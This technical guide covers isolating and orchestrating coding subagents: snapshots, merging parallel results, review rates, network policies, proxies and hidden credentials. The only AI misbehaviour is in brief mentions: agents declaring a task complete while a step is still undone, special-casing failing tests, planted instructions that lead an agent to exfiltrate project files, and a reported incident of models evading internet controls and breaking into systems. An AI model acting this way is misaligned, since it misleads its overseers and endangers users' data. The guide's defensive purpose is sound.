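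Part of the difference came from dividing the budget, which left some agents with too little to finish. But the new agents also inherited wrong solutions and kept working around them. They had the previous agent's files but not its understanding of them, so they had to rebuild that understanding. One used about 190,000 tokens this way, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. Choosing a good snapshot was also hard, because an agent can be very active without making progress.

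Snapshots did much better when the progress took a lot of work to repeat and wasn't in the code. In a separate test, the task depended on a database outside the Git repository. Agents that started from a full snapshot solved it in four of five runs, while those that started from scratch or received only the code changes never did. In the other snapshot run, the agent had the database but declared the task complete without doing the remaining step.

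Graviet works for Daytona, whose sandboxes the study used, so the poor result for snapshots is easier to believe than the good one. The researchers also designed the database task to need something that the code changes didn't include. The study is an unreviewed preprint that tested one inexpensive model, and a stronger model might recover better from a bad starting point.

For most coding subtasks, the orchestrator should discard the workspace and start again with a short note about what went wrong. Partial work is worth keeping if it took hours to produce or can't be rebuilt from the code. Even then, it shouldn't go into the parent's files. The orchestrator can save it, give it a digest and list it in the manifest as an input for the next subtask, whose result will go through the full closing procedure.

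Accepting only some of the changed files is risky because it creates a version that hasn't been tested. If a reviewer accepts the new `format.py` but keeps the old `parse.py`, the harness has to treat the combination as a new result and run the checks again.

### Keeping a record of the failure

Before deleting a workspace, the harness should save the changes, the commands with their output, the test results and the manifest's digest in a place that the next agent can't write to. If the date upgrade fails three times, the orchestrator needs these records to tell whether the agents made three different mistakes or all ran into the same faulty input.

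Rolling back an ordinary filesystem can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Zhong and colleagues point out that a ZFS rollback discards everything that happened after the snapshot, whereas YoloFS keeps abandoned changes in its journal. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can restore the files and keep the conversation, so the agent still has a record of what it tried. OpenAI's *Worktrees* says the Codex app saves a snapshot of a worktree's contents before deleting it and offers to restore them if the user reopens the conversation.

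A complaint on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Archiving an agent deletes its dirty worktree without confirmation*, shows what can happen without such a precaution. When a user archived an agent's conversation, Cursor deleted the worktree along with a lot of unsaved work. Reopening the conversation restored only the text. The reply advised users to commit or stash their changes in git before archiving.

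When an agent finishes, Longshot makes a "safety-net" git commit of anything the agent left uncommitted, so the orchestrator receives all the changes that Git tracks. However, Longshot then uploads the branch to a remote server before the orchestrator has seen it. If the agent has written a password into a file, the password leaves the sandbox too, and deleting the branch later may not remove every copy. Saving the changes to private storage next to the harness instead would preserve the same evidence.

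Saved records of failed attempts can contain secrets or planted instructions, so they need restricted access and a deletion date. The next agent should get a summary instead of the full record, because with the full record it may repeat the previous agent's mistakes.

### An example with 200 subtasks

Suppose an orchestrator receives the results of 200 subtasks, 110 good and 90 bad, where "bad" includes wrong, harmful and badly written changes. The numbers in this example are invented, though some are loosely based on METR's study.

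| Check | Bad changes stopped | Bad changes left | Good changes stopped | Good changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 90 | – | 110 |
| The agent reports success | 10 | 80 | 0 | 110 |
| All changes are inside the write set | 8 | 72 | 4 | 106 |
| Pinned tests pass | 22 | 50 | 4 | 102 |
| Hidden tests pass | 8 | 42 | 2 | 100 |
| A reviewer approves | 28 | 14 | 20 | 80 |

An orchestrator that trusted the agents' own reports would commit 190 results, 80 of them bad. With all the tests but no review, it would commit 142, of which 42 (30%) would be bad. That share is lower than in METR's study because agents are assumed to have improved. Adding the review would cut the bad commits to 14 out of 94 (15%).

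The drawback is that 30 good results are discarded, 20 of them by the reviewer. Each discarded result requires another attempt, whereas a bad commit may take days of work to find and repair. If a subtask's mistakes are easy to fix, it could be reasonable to skip the review and keep those 20 results.

Adding more checks helps only if they catch mistakes that the existing checks miss. Running the pinned tests a second time would stop almost none of the remaining 50 bad changes, because those changes have already passed these tests. The hidden tests stop eight of the 50 because the agents couldn't adapt their code to the hidden tests.

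The review stops more bad changes than any other check here, but it also depends most on the reviewer's attention. If a tired reviewer catches only 14 of the 42 bad changes instead of 28, the orchestrator commits 28 bad results along with the 80 good ones, and the share of bad commits rises from 15% to 26%. Reviewing the riskiest changes first and spreading the rest over several days or reviewers would help.

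## Combining the work of several subtasks

An orchestrator that runs several subtasks at once may need only one of the results or all of them. If it gives three agents the same repair job, it only has to choose the best result. If it has one agent change the code and another the documentation, the release needs both results, and they have to work together even though neither agent saw what the other was changing.

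### Rival attempts and BranchFS

Rivals should start from the same files and shouldn't affect each other. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, propose an arrangement for this with four rules:

- **Frozen parent.** The parent's files become read-only while the attempts run.
- **Isolated copies.** Each attempt has its own copy-on-write view of the files and its own group of processes.
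- **First commit wins.** The winner's changes go into the parent's files. The other attempts become invalid, and if one of them tries to commit, it gets the error `ESTALE`. An attempt that gives up deletes only its own changes, and the others carry on.
- **Nesting.** An attempt can start attempts of its own, which commit into its files and not into the original ones.

Freezing the parent removes the need to merge anything, because the winner's starting files are still the parent's current files when it commits.

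BranchFS handles the files. It runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, so it needs no administrator rights. To commit, it applies the winning attempt's deletions, copies the changed files into the parent, and raises a version counter to invalidate the other attempts.

Wang and Zheng propose `branch()`, a new Linux system call (a request that a program makes to the kernel). It would create the attempts' file views and processes together, and when one attempt committed, it would also end the others' processes. A harness that does this in separate steps can miss a process, for example one started just before the harness moves its parent into a controlled group. `branch()` is only a design so far, but a harness can already run each attempt in its own container and shut down the losing containers.

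In Wang and Zheng's tests, BranchFS created a branch in 292 to 317 microseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. A commit took 317 microseconds for 1 KB of changes, 514 for 100 KB and 2,100 for 1 MB, so only small commits finish in under a millisecond. The evaluation is preliminary. Each figure is the median of ten trials on one computer, and the tests measured only speed and did not involve real agents, competing commits or crashes.

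Wang and Zheng also found that BranchFS wrote a 50 MB file slightly faster than the ordinary filesystem, whereas Zhong and colleagues found writing about 85% slower. The results may differ partly because BranchFS ignores programs' requests to force data onto the disk until it commits. Zhong and colleagues also wrote in much smaller pieces, which adds more overhead in a filesystem that runs outside the kernel.

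### First success or best result

Taking the first success is reasonable if the test for success covers everything that matters. If three agents try different ways to install a package and one installation works, there is little reason to wait for the others. Passing tests is weaker evidence of success for code patches, since METR found that only about half of the patches that passed the tests were good enough to merge. Taking the first success also favours shortcuts. An agent that writes a special case for the failing test may finish in four minutes, and its commit then cancels a proper repair that would have taken 20.

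Suppose three attempts all pass the tests, and each has an independent 50% chance of being good. As in the earlier example with 200 subtasks, the reviewer approves 80% of good results and a third of bad ones.

| Rule | Good result committed | Bad result committed | Nothing committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first to pass the tests | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Review the first, discard the others | 40% | 17% | 43% |
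| Review all three, keep any approved one | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| Review all three without mistakes | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |

With this imperfect reviewer, about 29% of commits are bad whether there is one candidate or three. The extra candidates mainly make it less likely that the orchestrator has to start again. Commits improve only if the reviewer compares the candidates instead of just approving or rejecting each one. The benefit of extra candidates is likely to be smaller in practice than in the table, since agents with the same model and instructions tend to make the same mistakes.

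Wang and Zheng's Python library offers both rules. Its `Speculate` pattern commits the first success, while `BestOfN` runs every attempt and commits the one with the highest score. The score has to measure more than the visible tests, such as by using hidden tests or a reviewer's ranking, or every attempt that passes the visible tests will tie. The `Cascaded` pattern starts with one attempt and adds more only if it fails, which uses less compute when most attempts succeed.

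In the paper's example code for `branch()`, each attempt checks whether it has succeeded and then commits. An agent shouldn't approve its own work, so the harness should run the checks and issue the commit. The harness should also keep the other attempts until one result has passed the whole closing procedure, because the first commit invalidates the rest.

### Two results that are both needed

Suppose the orchestrator adds a second subtask to the date upgrade to update the documentation in `docs/dates`. Both agents also need to edit `config/dates.toml`, which contains the date patterns for the application and the documentation, so the orchestrator adds the file to both write sets. The agents start at the same time from the same revision.

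The harness can record the digest of the configuration file at the start and compare it with the digest of the parent's current file before each commit. BranchFS isn't suitable here because the first result to commit would invalidate the other. The digests below are invented.

| Event | Digest at the start | Parent's current digest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code result arrives | 4d0a7c52 | 4d0a7c52 | Commit |
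| The documentation result arrives | 4d0a7c52 | 9be31f06 | Stale |

Committing the code changed the file, so the documentation result is based on an old version. Without the comparison, the harness would overwrite the new version with the documentation agent's and silently undo part of the upgrade.

Hua and colleagues use this method for every edit. Each edit includes the hash of the file version it started from. If the accepted file has changed since then, the system leaves the edit for an agent or reviewer to reconcile.

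Checking only the files that a subtask changed can miss outdated results. The documentation agent also read `src/dates/format.py` to describe it, and the upgrade has since changed that file, so the agent's pages may now be wrong even if nobody else edited them. Comparing the digest of the whole repository would detect this, but every commit would then make all the other results stale. It is more practical to compare the files and directories that the subtask read or changed.

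The harness has to compare and commit in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two results can both pass the comparison before either is committed. Locking the parent's files prevents this. In a Git repository, the harness can instead have Git move the branch only if it still points to the expected commit.

If the results are useful only together, the orchestrator should combine them in a separate workspace and then apply everything to the parent's files at once. Committing them one at a time could, for example, leave users with documentation for a date format that the application doesn't support yet.

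### Merging, rerunning or refusing a stale result

Merging makes sense when the changes are small and don't depend on each other. Git compares both versions with their common starting point and keeps both sets of edits if they are in different places. The merged files then need the full closing procedure.

If the subtask relied on something that has changed, as the documentation agent did, it is better to rerun it. The new attempt should start from the current files, with a short note about the change.

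The orchestrator should reject the combined result if the agents made incompatible decisions, for example if the code puts the day first in dates and the documentation puts the month first. Rerunning a subtask may not resolve the conflict unless the orchestrator decides which decision is right and tells the agent.

Whoever merges the work needs to know what it is meant to do. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same program, and one stored students as a list while the other used a dictionary. A merging agent given the full specification produced a program that passed 30 of 31 tests. Another, given only the bare function signatures and an accurate report of the conflicts, produced one that passed two. The example covers only one program, but it is a good reason to include both subtasks' instructions with the conflicting files.

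The orchestrator could have avoided the conflict by keeping the configuration file out of both write sets and making the edits itself, as it already does with the file of library versions. Or it could have started the documentation after committing the code. That takes longer, but the documentation depends on the code anyway.

### When a clean merge breaks the program

Suppose the new date library writes its patterns differently from the old one. The code agent converts the application's pattern, and the documentation agent, still working with the old library, adds a pattern for its examples. Git merges the file like this:

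```
[application]
default_format = "DD/MM/YYYY"    # the code agent changed this line

[documentation]
example_format = "%d %B %Y"      # the documentation agent added this line
```

Git reports no conflict because the edits are on different lines, and each agent's version works on its own. But in the merged version, the documentation passes an old-style pattern to the new library, so its examples come out wrong.

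*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a textual conflict, the merge tool can't combine the files. In a build conflict, the tool combines them, but the program fails to compile or to pass an automatic code check. In a semantic conflict, the program builds but behaves wrongly. A clean merge rules out only textual conflicts.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example with an online price list. One agent adds a cache, which keeps recently used prices in memory, and makes the existing update function clear the old price from it. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After the merge, the new function changes a price from 100 to 80 in the database but doesn't clear the cache, so customers still see 100.

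The researchers measured such failures by counting tests that passed with each change alone but failed with both. They built tasks around 12 functions from Django, a web framework. A script changed a function, for instance by renaming it, while an agent that didn't know about the change wrote code that called the function. The combined changes failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a short message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded.

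Those tasks were designed to fail. On 417 pairs of real changes from Django's history, the researchers found one such failure in 834 runs. The rate is probably higher for unreviewed work, because developers had already reviewed the original changes and may have made them compatible. The researchers also left out pairs with textual conflicts. Neither figure measures how often parallel agents break each other's work in practice.

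*CodeCRDT* (2025), a system that automatically merges agents' edits as the agents write, comes closer to ordinary parallel work. A manual check of 60 of its 600 runs found semantic conflicts in roughly 5–10%. This estimate is very rough, because the paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which are hard to reconcile with it.

The orchestrator therefore has to test the combined program with the tests from all the subtasks. It should also run the same tests on each result separately, or it may blame the merge for a fault that one result already had. Xia and colleagues at first ran each change against only its own tests but ran the combination against both sets. Nearly all the apparent conflicts disappeared when they corrected this.

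Testing every pair of results isn't practical when there are many. Ten results already make 45 pairs, and testing pairs can miss failures that occur only when three changes are combined. It is simpler to add one result at a time and run the tests after each addition. If the tests start to fail, the latest addition triggered the failure, though the bug may be in an earlier one.

But old tests can miss new problems. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports that when agents built whole repositories, 108 of the 197 tests that broke after certain edits never passed again. In one setup, the main agent rechecked nearly every change to shared code, but mostly with inputs it had already stored. For the date upgrade, the orchestrator should add a test that formats the documentation's examples with the new library.

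### Delegation inside a subtask

A subtask's agent may also have results to combine. Suppose the agent on the date upgrade can't decide whether to adapt the old parser or rewrite it, so it has a separate agent try each approach. The winning attempt is committed to the date upgrade's workspace, which the orchestrator can still discard.

BranchFS supports this kind of nesting, but the harness still has to enforce the limits at each level. An inner agent's write set should lie within the delegating agent's, and its access to other files and the network shouldn't be wider. Otherwise an agent could get around its own limits by delegating.

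The orchestrator should compare the final workspace with the original pinned revision rather than rely on the checks made inside the subtask, because the agent on the date upgrade may have edited the parser after accepting it. If the whole date upgrade becomes stale, its inner attempts also have an outdated starting point, even if their digests match the workspace they came from.

### When one subtask's output becomes another's input

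After committing the date upgrade, the orchestrator can hash the new files and put them in the documentation subtask's manifest. The documentation agent then reads exactly the version that passed the checks, even if another agent changes the code in the meantime.

However, a digest makes an accepted mistake just as stable as correct work. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, agents proved a theorem under an extra condition that most of the relevant mathematical objects don't meet. The proof checker accepted the proof because it was correct for the narrower theorem, and the agents built many later results on it. A person eventually noticed the condition during a review, and the agents had to reorganise many of the earlier arguments to remove it. The paper describes such mistakes as taking the most work to correct.

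Notes can spread errors too. In the same project, an inexpensive agent searches the mathematical library and writes a memo, which a later agent receives as read-only background. If the memo is wrong, the later agent can't correct it and may treat it as a reliable reference. The orchestrator should mark which inputs came from other agents and ask the later agent to report any suspected errors.

Even a low error rate matters in a long chain of subtasks where each depends on the result before it. In the example with 200 subtasks, 80 of the 94 committed results were good, or about 85%. In a chain of five such results with independent errors, the chance that all are good is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Results that many later subtasks will use therefore warrant more careful review.

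The manifests also help with the repair, because they show which subtasks used a faulty output. Suppose a translation used the new documentation, which used the date upgrade, while a repair to the search page used neither. If the date upgrade turns out to be wrong, the orchestrator has to redo the documentation and the translation but can keep the search repair. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a model and agent system for long office and research tasks, likewise invalidates only the work that depends on what changed.

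This works less well if every manifest lists the entire repository under one digest. The search repair would then appear to depend on the date upgrade just because it started later. Listing only the directories each subtask needs leaves fewer results to redo.

### Explicit merging and a single publisher

The most direct design gives each subagent its own copy and requires the orchestrator to merge or discard it explicitly. For example, Longshot returns each agent's changes as a Git branch, and BranchFS has separate commit and abort commands.

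*Apodex 1.1* also separates finishing a subtask from accepting its result. When a subagent reports back, its item on the shared task list stays open until the coordinating agent judges the result good enough. The system gives its final answer only when every item is either resolved or cancelled, so it can't leave out a part by accident.

For the final files, *Apodex 1.1* lets only one agent publish at a time. Every agent can read the supplied files in `/inputs` and work in `/workspace`. Depending on the installation, each subagent has a private workspace there, or all of them share one and are expected to use different paths. Finished files go to `/outputs` under stricter rules:

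1. One agent receives temporary permission to publish, and the system takes a snapshot of `/outputs`.
2. The agent lists the exact paths it will publish. The system's file and shell tools refuse its writes to other paths in `/outputs`, and they refuse other agents' writes there altogether, except in a shared scratch directory that isn't part of the delivery.
3. At the end, the system compares each listed file with the snapshot. An empty file doesn't count as delivered, nor does an old file with the right name.
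4. The system also checks whether the agent's final answer claims any files that aren't on the list, and it reports an incomplete delivery instead of calling it a success.

In the date example, the code and documentation agents would leave their versions of `dates.toml` in the workspace, and the publisher would write the final one. This prevents two agents from overwriting each other's final files. It also catches a missing file, which a write set alone would allow. But the publisher can still combine the patterns wrongly, so the orchestrator has to test the result as before.

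The restriction on `/outputs` also depends mainly on the system's own tools. They reject commands whose output paths they can't determine, and only some installations add a read-only mount as a second barrier. *Apodex 1.1* can't restore the files to an earlier state either, so an orchestrator needs its own snapshot to undo a bad publication.

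## Allowing network access

A coding subtask may need the network to install packages, read documentation or run tests against a service such as a shared database. In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's president Mark Cavage says that an agent first tries to change its environment, for example by installing packages or starting databases. A harness inside the sandbox also needs the network to contact the model's provider at every step, while a harness outside can make those calls without giving the sandbox a connection.

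### What a network connection weakens

Network access weakens isolation because nobody can recall data that has left the sandbox. Suppose the project folder for the date upgrade contains an access key for a cloud service, and the agent publishes it by mistake. The owner would have little time to react. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put decoy keys in container images and published the images without advertising them. In the first round of 100 images, bots used more than half of the Amazon Web Services keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes, with the fastest taking 7.86 seconds. The registry's download counter lags by five or six minutes, so an owner watching it would usually notice the first download too late.

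Network access weakens integrity because it lets the agent read content that isn't in the manifest. A web page or a list of available packages may change between two attempts, which would make the attempts no longer comparable. The content may also be malicious. Raj (2026) reports in *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* that malicious versions of several popular JavaScript packages appeared on August 4. They had valid signatures because they came through the project's own publishing process. An agent that installed the latest versions that day could have received the malicious ones from the official registry.

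Network access makes a subtask harder to reverse because deleting the workspace doesn't undo changes to remote services. Open connections also complicate snapshots, since the harness can restore a program to an earlier state but not the server it's connected to. *DeltaBox* avoids this problem for model calls by keeping the connections in a separate program, outside the processes it saves and restores.

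### No network

The strictest option is a sandbox with no outside connection. The agent on the date upgrade can still do its whole job, because the manifest includes the repository, the packages and the test data. It can also start a web server or a database inside the sandbox to test against, since programs in the same sandbox can connect to each other.

This fails when the agent needs something nobody foresaw. If the new date library requires a time-zone package that isn't in the bundle, the agent can't download it. It may write its own replacement, which is worse than stopping. The instructions should require it to end the task as "blocked" and name the missing package.

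Secrets can still leave the sandbox in the result. If the agent copies a key into a source file and the orchestrator commits that file to a public repository, the key becomes public. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* reports that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at roughly twice the baseline rate. Searching the changed files for keys is therefore a useful addition to the closing checks, whatever network access the subtask had.

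### Fetching first and running offline

An offline subtask still needs its packages, so the harness has to download them beforehand. For the date upgrade, this takes five steps:

1. The orchestrator prepares a lock file with the exact version and digest of every package.
2. The harness starts a sandbox that can reach the package registry. This sandbox receives the lock file, but no source code, test data or credentials.
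3. The package manager downloads the packages, checks their digests and installs them. Any install scripts run at this point.
4. The harness hashes the installed files, adds the digest to the manifest and deletes the sandbox.
5. The agent starts in a new sandbox that has the installed packages and the project's files, but no network.

A malicious package therefore never has access to the network and to data worth stealing at the same time. The JavaScript packages from August contained a script that ran before installation. In the fetching sandbox, that script could have read only the lock file and other packages.

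Other malicious code runs only when a program loads the package. *Trojanized Microsoft SDK* (Kennedy, 2026) describes three releases of `durabletask`, Microsoft's Python package, that stole cloud credentials as soon as a program imported the package. In the date upgrade, code like this would first run when the agent starts the tests. It could read any key in the project folder but couldn't send it anywhere. The orchestrator should keep its own test runs offline for the same reason. The package would still be dangerous in the released application, so someone has to check new versions before the orchestrator accepts them.

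The main inconvenience is that every missing package requires another fetch and a new manifest. That might happen once during the date upgrade, but it would be tedious for an agent trying ten different libraries. The orchestrator can reduce the extra rounds by fetching extra material up front. For the date upgrade, it could include the library's documentation, its changelog and a few neighbouring versions.

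### A proxy that serves only listed digests

A proxy is a program that receives network requests and either answers them or passes them on. Here it runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox can't connect to anything else. The proxy has a store of approved packages and a list like this one, with invented digests:

```
date-library    4.2.0     sha256:c417e0b2
date-library    4.2.1     sha256:08fa96d3
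timezone-data   2026.3    sha256:e62b175f
```

When the package installer requests a file, the proxy finds it in the store, checks its digest and returns it. The proxy refuses all other requests. The list can contain thousands of packages, so the orchestrator doesn't have to predict which ones the agent will need. The proxy also records which packages the agent downloads, so the harness can add them to the manifest for a retry.

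The agent working on the date upgrade could now switch to version 4.2.1 if 4.2.0 has a bug, or add the missing time-zone package. It still couldn't read a forum post about an error message. It also couldn't install packages whose install scripts download more files, unless the store contains an installed copy.

Before downloading a file, a package installer usually requests a list of available versions from the registry, and this list changes whenever somebody publishes a new version. The package digests don't keep the list constant, so the proxy should generate it from the approved list. The installer then has the same choices on every attempt.

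A malicious package approved by mistake remains a risk. The agent's requests can also leak information. If the proxy passed unknown package names on to a public registry, the agent could send out a secret by requesting a package with that name, so it is safer to answer only from the store. The store needs ongoing maintenance, so this option suits organisations that run many subtasks better than someone who runs a few.

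### A list of permitted addresses

An address list limits which sites the sandbox can contact, but doesn't control what those sites return. The example for Python packages in Collabnix's *Network Control and Proxy-Managed Credentials* lists `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. The installer looks up a package at the first address and downloads it from the second, so installations fail if the list includes only `pypi.org`.

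The limit has to cover every kind of traffic, not just web requests. Docker's sandboxes allow TCP connections, which most programs use, only if a rule matches the destination. They turn off UDP, another common protocol, by default and block ICMP, which the `ping` command uses.

Name lookups need a limit too. Before a program connects to `pypi.org`, it looks up the site's numerical address on a DNS server. A program can leak data by putting it in an invented name, because the lookup can reach whoever runs the DNS server for that domain. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends using only trusted DNS servers. Docker's address list once failed to cover name lookups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities. According to Docker's documentation, its policy now applies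 to them.

Suppose the orchestrator permits the two Python addresses and also `api.github.com`, so the agent can read bug reports about the date library. The agent has a GitHub login for this purpose.

| Request during the date upgrade | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up the library's versions at `pypi.org` | Permitted |
| Download a version from `files.pythonhosted.org` | Permitted |
| Download time-zone data from another site during installation | Refused, so the installation fails |
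| Open the library's documentation site | Refused |
| Read a bug report through `api.github.com` | Permitted |
| Post a comment there that contains the project's code | Permitted, if the login allows comments |

The list treats the last two requests the same because they go to the same address. A proxy that can see the whole request can be stricter, for instance by allowing requests that read from GitHub and refusing those that write. Docker (2026) describes rules in its release notes that also match the path and parameters of a web address. It also mentions that blocking a hostname is less reliable when the blocked site shares an IP address with a permitted one.

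When an installation fails, people tend to add the blocked address to the allowed list. Docker's sandboxes make this easier by reporting which connections the policy refused. But each address stays allowed after the problem is solved. The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) reports Docker's warning that a policy that refuses everything except a long list of addresses is closer to permitting everything than it looks.

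The permitted list may also be long by default. Codeminer42's *Everything You Need to Know About Docker AI Sandboxes* found that with Docker's policy set to "deny", GitHub, package registries and the model's provider were already on the list. Whoever sets up the sandbox should read the default list and remove what the subtask doesn't need. The date upgrade, for example, doesn't need a JavaScript registry.

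### What a permitted service can reach

Permitting an address gives the sandbox indirect access to whatever the service at that address can reach. For example, if the orchestrator permits a translation service that accepts web addresses, the agent can ask it to translate a page at an unlisted address. The service fetches the page from its own computers, where the sandbox's network limit doesn't apply.

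Services can also start other programs. If the agent pushes a git commit to GitHub, the repository's automated checks may run the new code on a machine with open network access and its own secrets. A company's test service may be able to send email or read a customer database. In both cases, the sandbox contacts only a permitted address, but the effects occur elsewhere.

Allowing an address also doesn't limit whose account the agent uses there. An agent that can reach a cloud storage service can usually reach every customer's storage on it, including an attacker's. Planted instructions could supply the attacker's login and tell the agent to upload the project to the attacker's account. The proxy can prevent this by removing any login that comes from inside the sandbox and adding only approved ones.

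Before permitting an address, the orchestrator should therefore find out what the service can contact, what it can change and who can read the data it receives. For the date upgrade, saving the relevant bug reports as text and listing them in the manifest would be better than permitting `api.github.com`.

Services on the user's own computer need the same caution, since a development database often has no password. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that each sandbox has a separate network and can't connect directly to other sandboxes. A sandbox can reach a host service only through a connection that the policy controls.

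A capable model may also get past the network limit itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models evaded controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It is therefore unwise to rely on the network limit alone to protect valuable secrets in a sandbox.

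### Open access

With open access, the agent working on the date upgrade can read any documentation, search for error messages and install any package. No step fails because of a blocked request, but an attacker can plant instructions in a web page that get the agent to send the project's files to any address. The run is also nearly impossible to repeat exactly, because nobody can keep the whole web from changing.

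Open access can still be reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing private and the agent has no logins. For example, an orchestrator choosing a date library could have one agent, with no access to the project, research the options online and write a memo. A second agent then reads the memo offline and edits the code. The memo may contain planted instructions, but the second agent can't send out the project's files because it has no network connection. It could still write harmful code, so its changes need the usual review.

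### Credentials that the agent never sees

Some subtasks need a service that requires a login, such as a company's private package registry. The simplest way to provide one is to put the password or key inside the sandbox, where the agent can print it or write it into a file. A proxy outside the sandbox can keep the key from the agent altogether. DZone follows one request from a Docker sandbox to Anthropic's model service:

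1. The agent's program sends the request without a key.
2. The request reaches a proxy on the user's computer, outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks that the destination is on the permitted list.
4. The proxy adds the key, which is stored outside the sandbox, and forwards the request to Anthropic.

According to Docker, the key itself never enters the virtual machine, so the agent can't print it or put it in a source file. This protects even a key that the task needs, which restricting what the agent can read can't do.

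Encryption makes the fourth step harder because web traffic is normally encrypted all the way from the program to the service, so a proxy in between can't add anything to it. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* explains that, for services that need a key, the program's encrypted connection ends at Docker's proxy, whose certificate the sandbox is set up to trust. The proxy can read everything the agent exchanges with those services, so its logs may need as much protection as the keys. A program that accepts only the service's own certificate will fail to connect.

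The proxy also has to tie each key to particular destinations. Otherwise, the agent could send a request to an attacker's server and the proxy would add the key to it. Since version 0.51.0, Docker's proxy has ignored custom keys without a destination. PCQuest reports that on November 30, 2026, Docker patched a flaw in its sandboxes that could have exposed users' keys to destinations they hadn't authorised.

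Hiding the key doesn't stop the agent from misusing it, because the proxy adds the key to every request that its rules allow. If a GitHub key has permission to delete repositories and the proxy's rules don't block deletion, the agent can delete one without ever seeing the key. The request looks to GitHub like any other from the key's owner.

The same applies to the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers. As @IT explains, Docker connects the sandbox to the program that manages these keys on the user's computer, so commands such as `git push` work. Code in the sandbox can't copy a key, but it can log in with one while the sandbox is running. Docker's network policy limits which servers the code can log in to.

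Hiding the key does limit how long the misuse can last, because it ends when the harness shuts down the sandbox. A stolen key works until somebody replaces it. After a flaw that affected API keys, Daytona (2026), which provides agent sandboxes, asked customers to replace the affected keys and search their logs for unexplained activity.

The key should have as few permissions as possible, to limit what the agent can do in the meantime. In the decoy experiment that Help Net Security describes, bots used up the balance of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but they made no paid requests with keys whose permissions the researchers had restricted. For the date upgrade, a key to the private registry should allow only downloads and expire when the subtask ends. It must not allow the creation of new keys, because the agent could request one and read it in the reply. A key for a paid service also needs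 a spending limit.

Docker's *Highlights from AWS re:Invent* argues that an agent should have only the credential for its model provider, and that the tools around it should hold all the others. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the agent's commands don't need even the model provider's credential. A tool can also allow fewer actions than its credential permits. For example, a tool that only downloads a named package from the private registry is safer than letting the agent write its own requests for the proxy to authenticate.

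### NVIDIA's required controls

A network limit applies only while a program runs inside the sandbox. If the agent writes a file that another program later executes outside, the limit no longer applies. This helps explain why NVIDIA, whose security testers consider three controls mandatory for agents, includes two that concern files:

- **Block network connections except to approved destinations.** Otherwise an attacker who has planted instructions can take data out or control the machine remotely.
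- **Block writes outside the workspace.** Some files there run automatically, such as the one the shell reads at startup, and others determine where programs send data. An attacker who changes them can get code to run outside the sandbox or redirect secrets.
- **Block writes to configuration files everywhere, including inside the workspace.** Agents' settings can contain commands that often run outside the sandbox. If a harmful setting gets into a repository, it can also affect everyone who copies that repository.

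The contained date upgrade already meets the second requirement, because the agent can write only to its private copy. The third requirement needs an extra rule if a subtask's write set includes the project's root directory, which often holds agents' configuration files. NVIDIA doesn't want the harness to offer approval for changes to these files. If a setting has to change, the user should edit the file by hand.

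NVIDIA recommends asking a person to approve each connection that isn't on the list, and considers it inadequate to let one approval cover all later uses. This is safer only if people read the requests, and Claude Code's users approve nearly all of them. Many subtasks also run with nobody watching. It is better for the harness to refuse the connection and report it to the orchestrator, which can decide whether to fetch the missing input and start again. NVIDIA also suggests a company-wide blocklist that individual users can't override, which would keep a hasty approval from opening a connection to the most dangerous destinations.

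## Allowing writes that cannot be discarded

Some subtasks have to make changes that the harness can't discard. A user may want the agent to edit the real project files, or the task may be to send a message or update a shared database. A mistake in such a subtask takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

### Direct mounts and private clones

With a direct mount, the default in Docker's sandboxes, the agent works in the user's own project directory. Docker's *Workspace trust* explains that the agent can create, change or delete any file there without asking. With a private clone, the agent works in a separate repository, and the user's files stay the same until someone brings the changes over.

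The difference matters when something goes wrong during the date upgrade:

| Event | Direct mount | Private clone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent empties `format.py` | The user's file is empty | The clone's file is empty |
| The user edits the same file during the run | One edit may overwrite the other | Git compares the edits when someone merges them |
| The sandbox crashes halfway | The project contains half an upgrade | The project is unchanged |
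| The agent deletes a branch | The user loses the branch | The clone loses the branch |

Git offers little protection in a direct mount, because the agent can also write to the `.git` directory, where Git keeps the project's history. Docker's `--branch` option has the agent work on its own branch, but the sandbox still mounts the full repository. Docker describes the option as a convenience, not a security boundary.

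A direct mount is useful when the user wants to watch the work and correct it along the way. Many web developers run a server that reloads the application whenever a file changes, so they see each edit in the browser within seconds. But if that server runs on the user's machine, it also runs the agent's code there, outside the sandbox and before anyone has read it. Running the server inside the sandbox avoids this.

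Anyone who needs a direct mount should first copy the project to a place the agent can't write to. The harness can then mount the project read-only, except for the declared write set (here, `src/dates` and `tests/dates`). The agent can't commit to git in this setup, but the user can after the review.

### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

Agents' own configuration files aren't the only ones that can get a command run outside the sandbox. Docker's documentation lists several other kinds that ordinary tools may run later, often with the user's access to files and the network:

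| Files | What makes them run | Where they run |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks in `.git/hooks` | Committing, pushing and other Git operations | The user's machine |
| Build files such as `Makefile` and `package.json` | Building the project or installing its packages | The user's machine |
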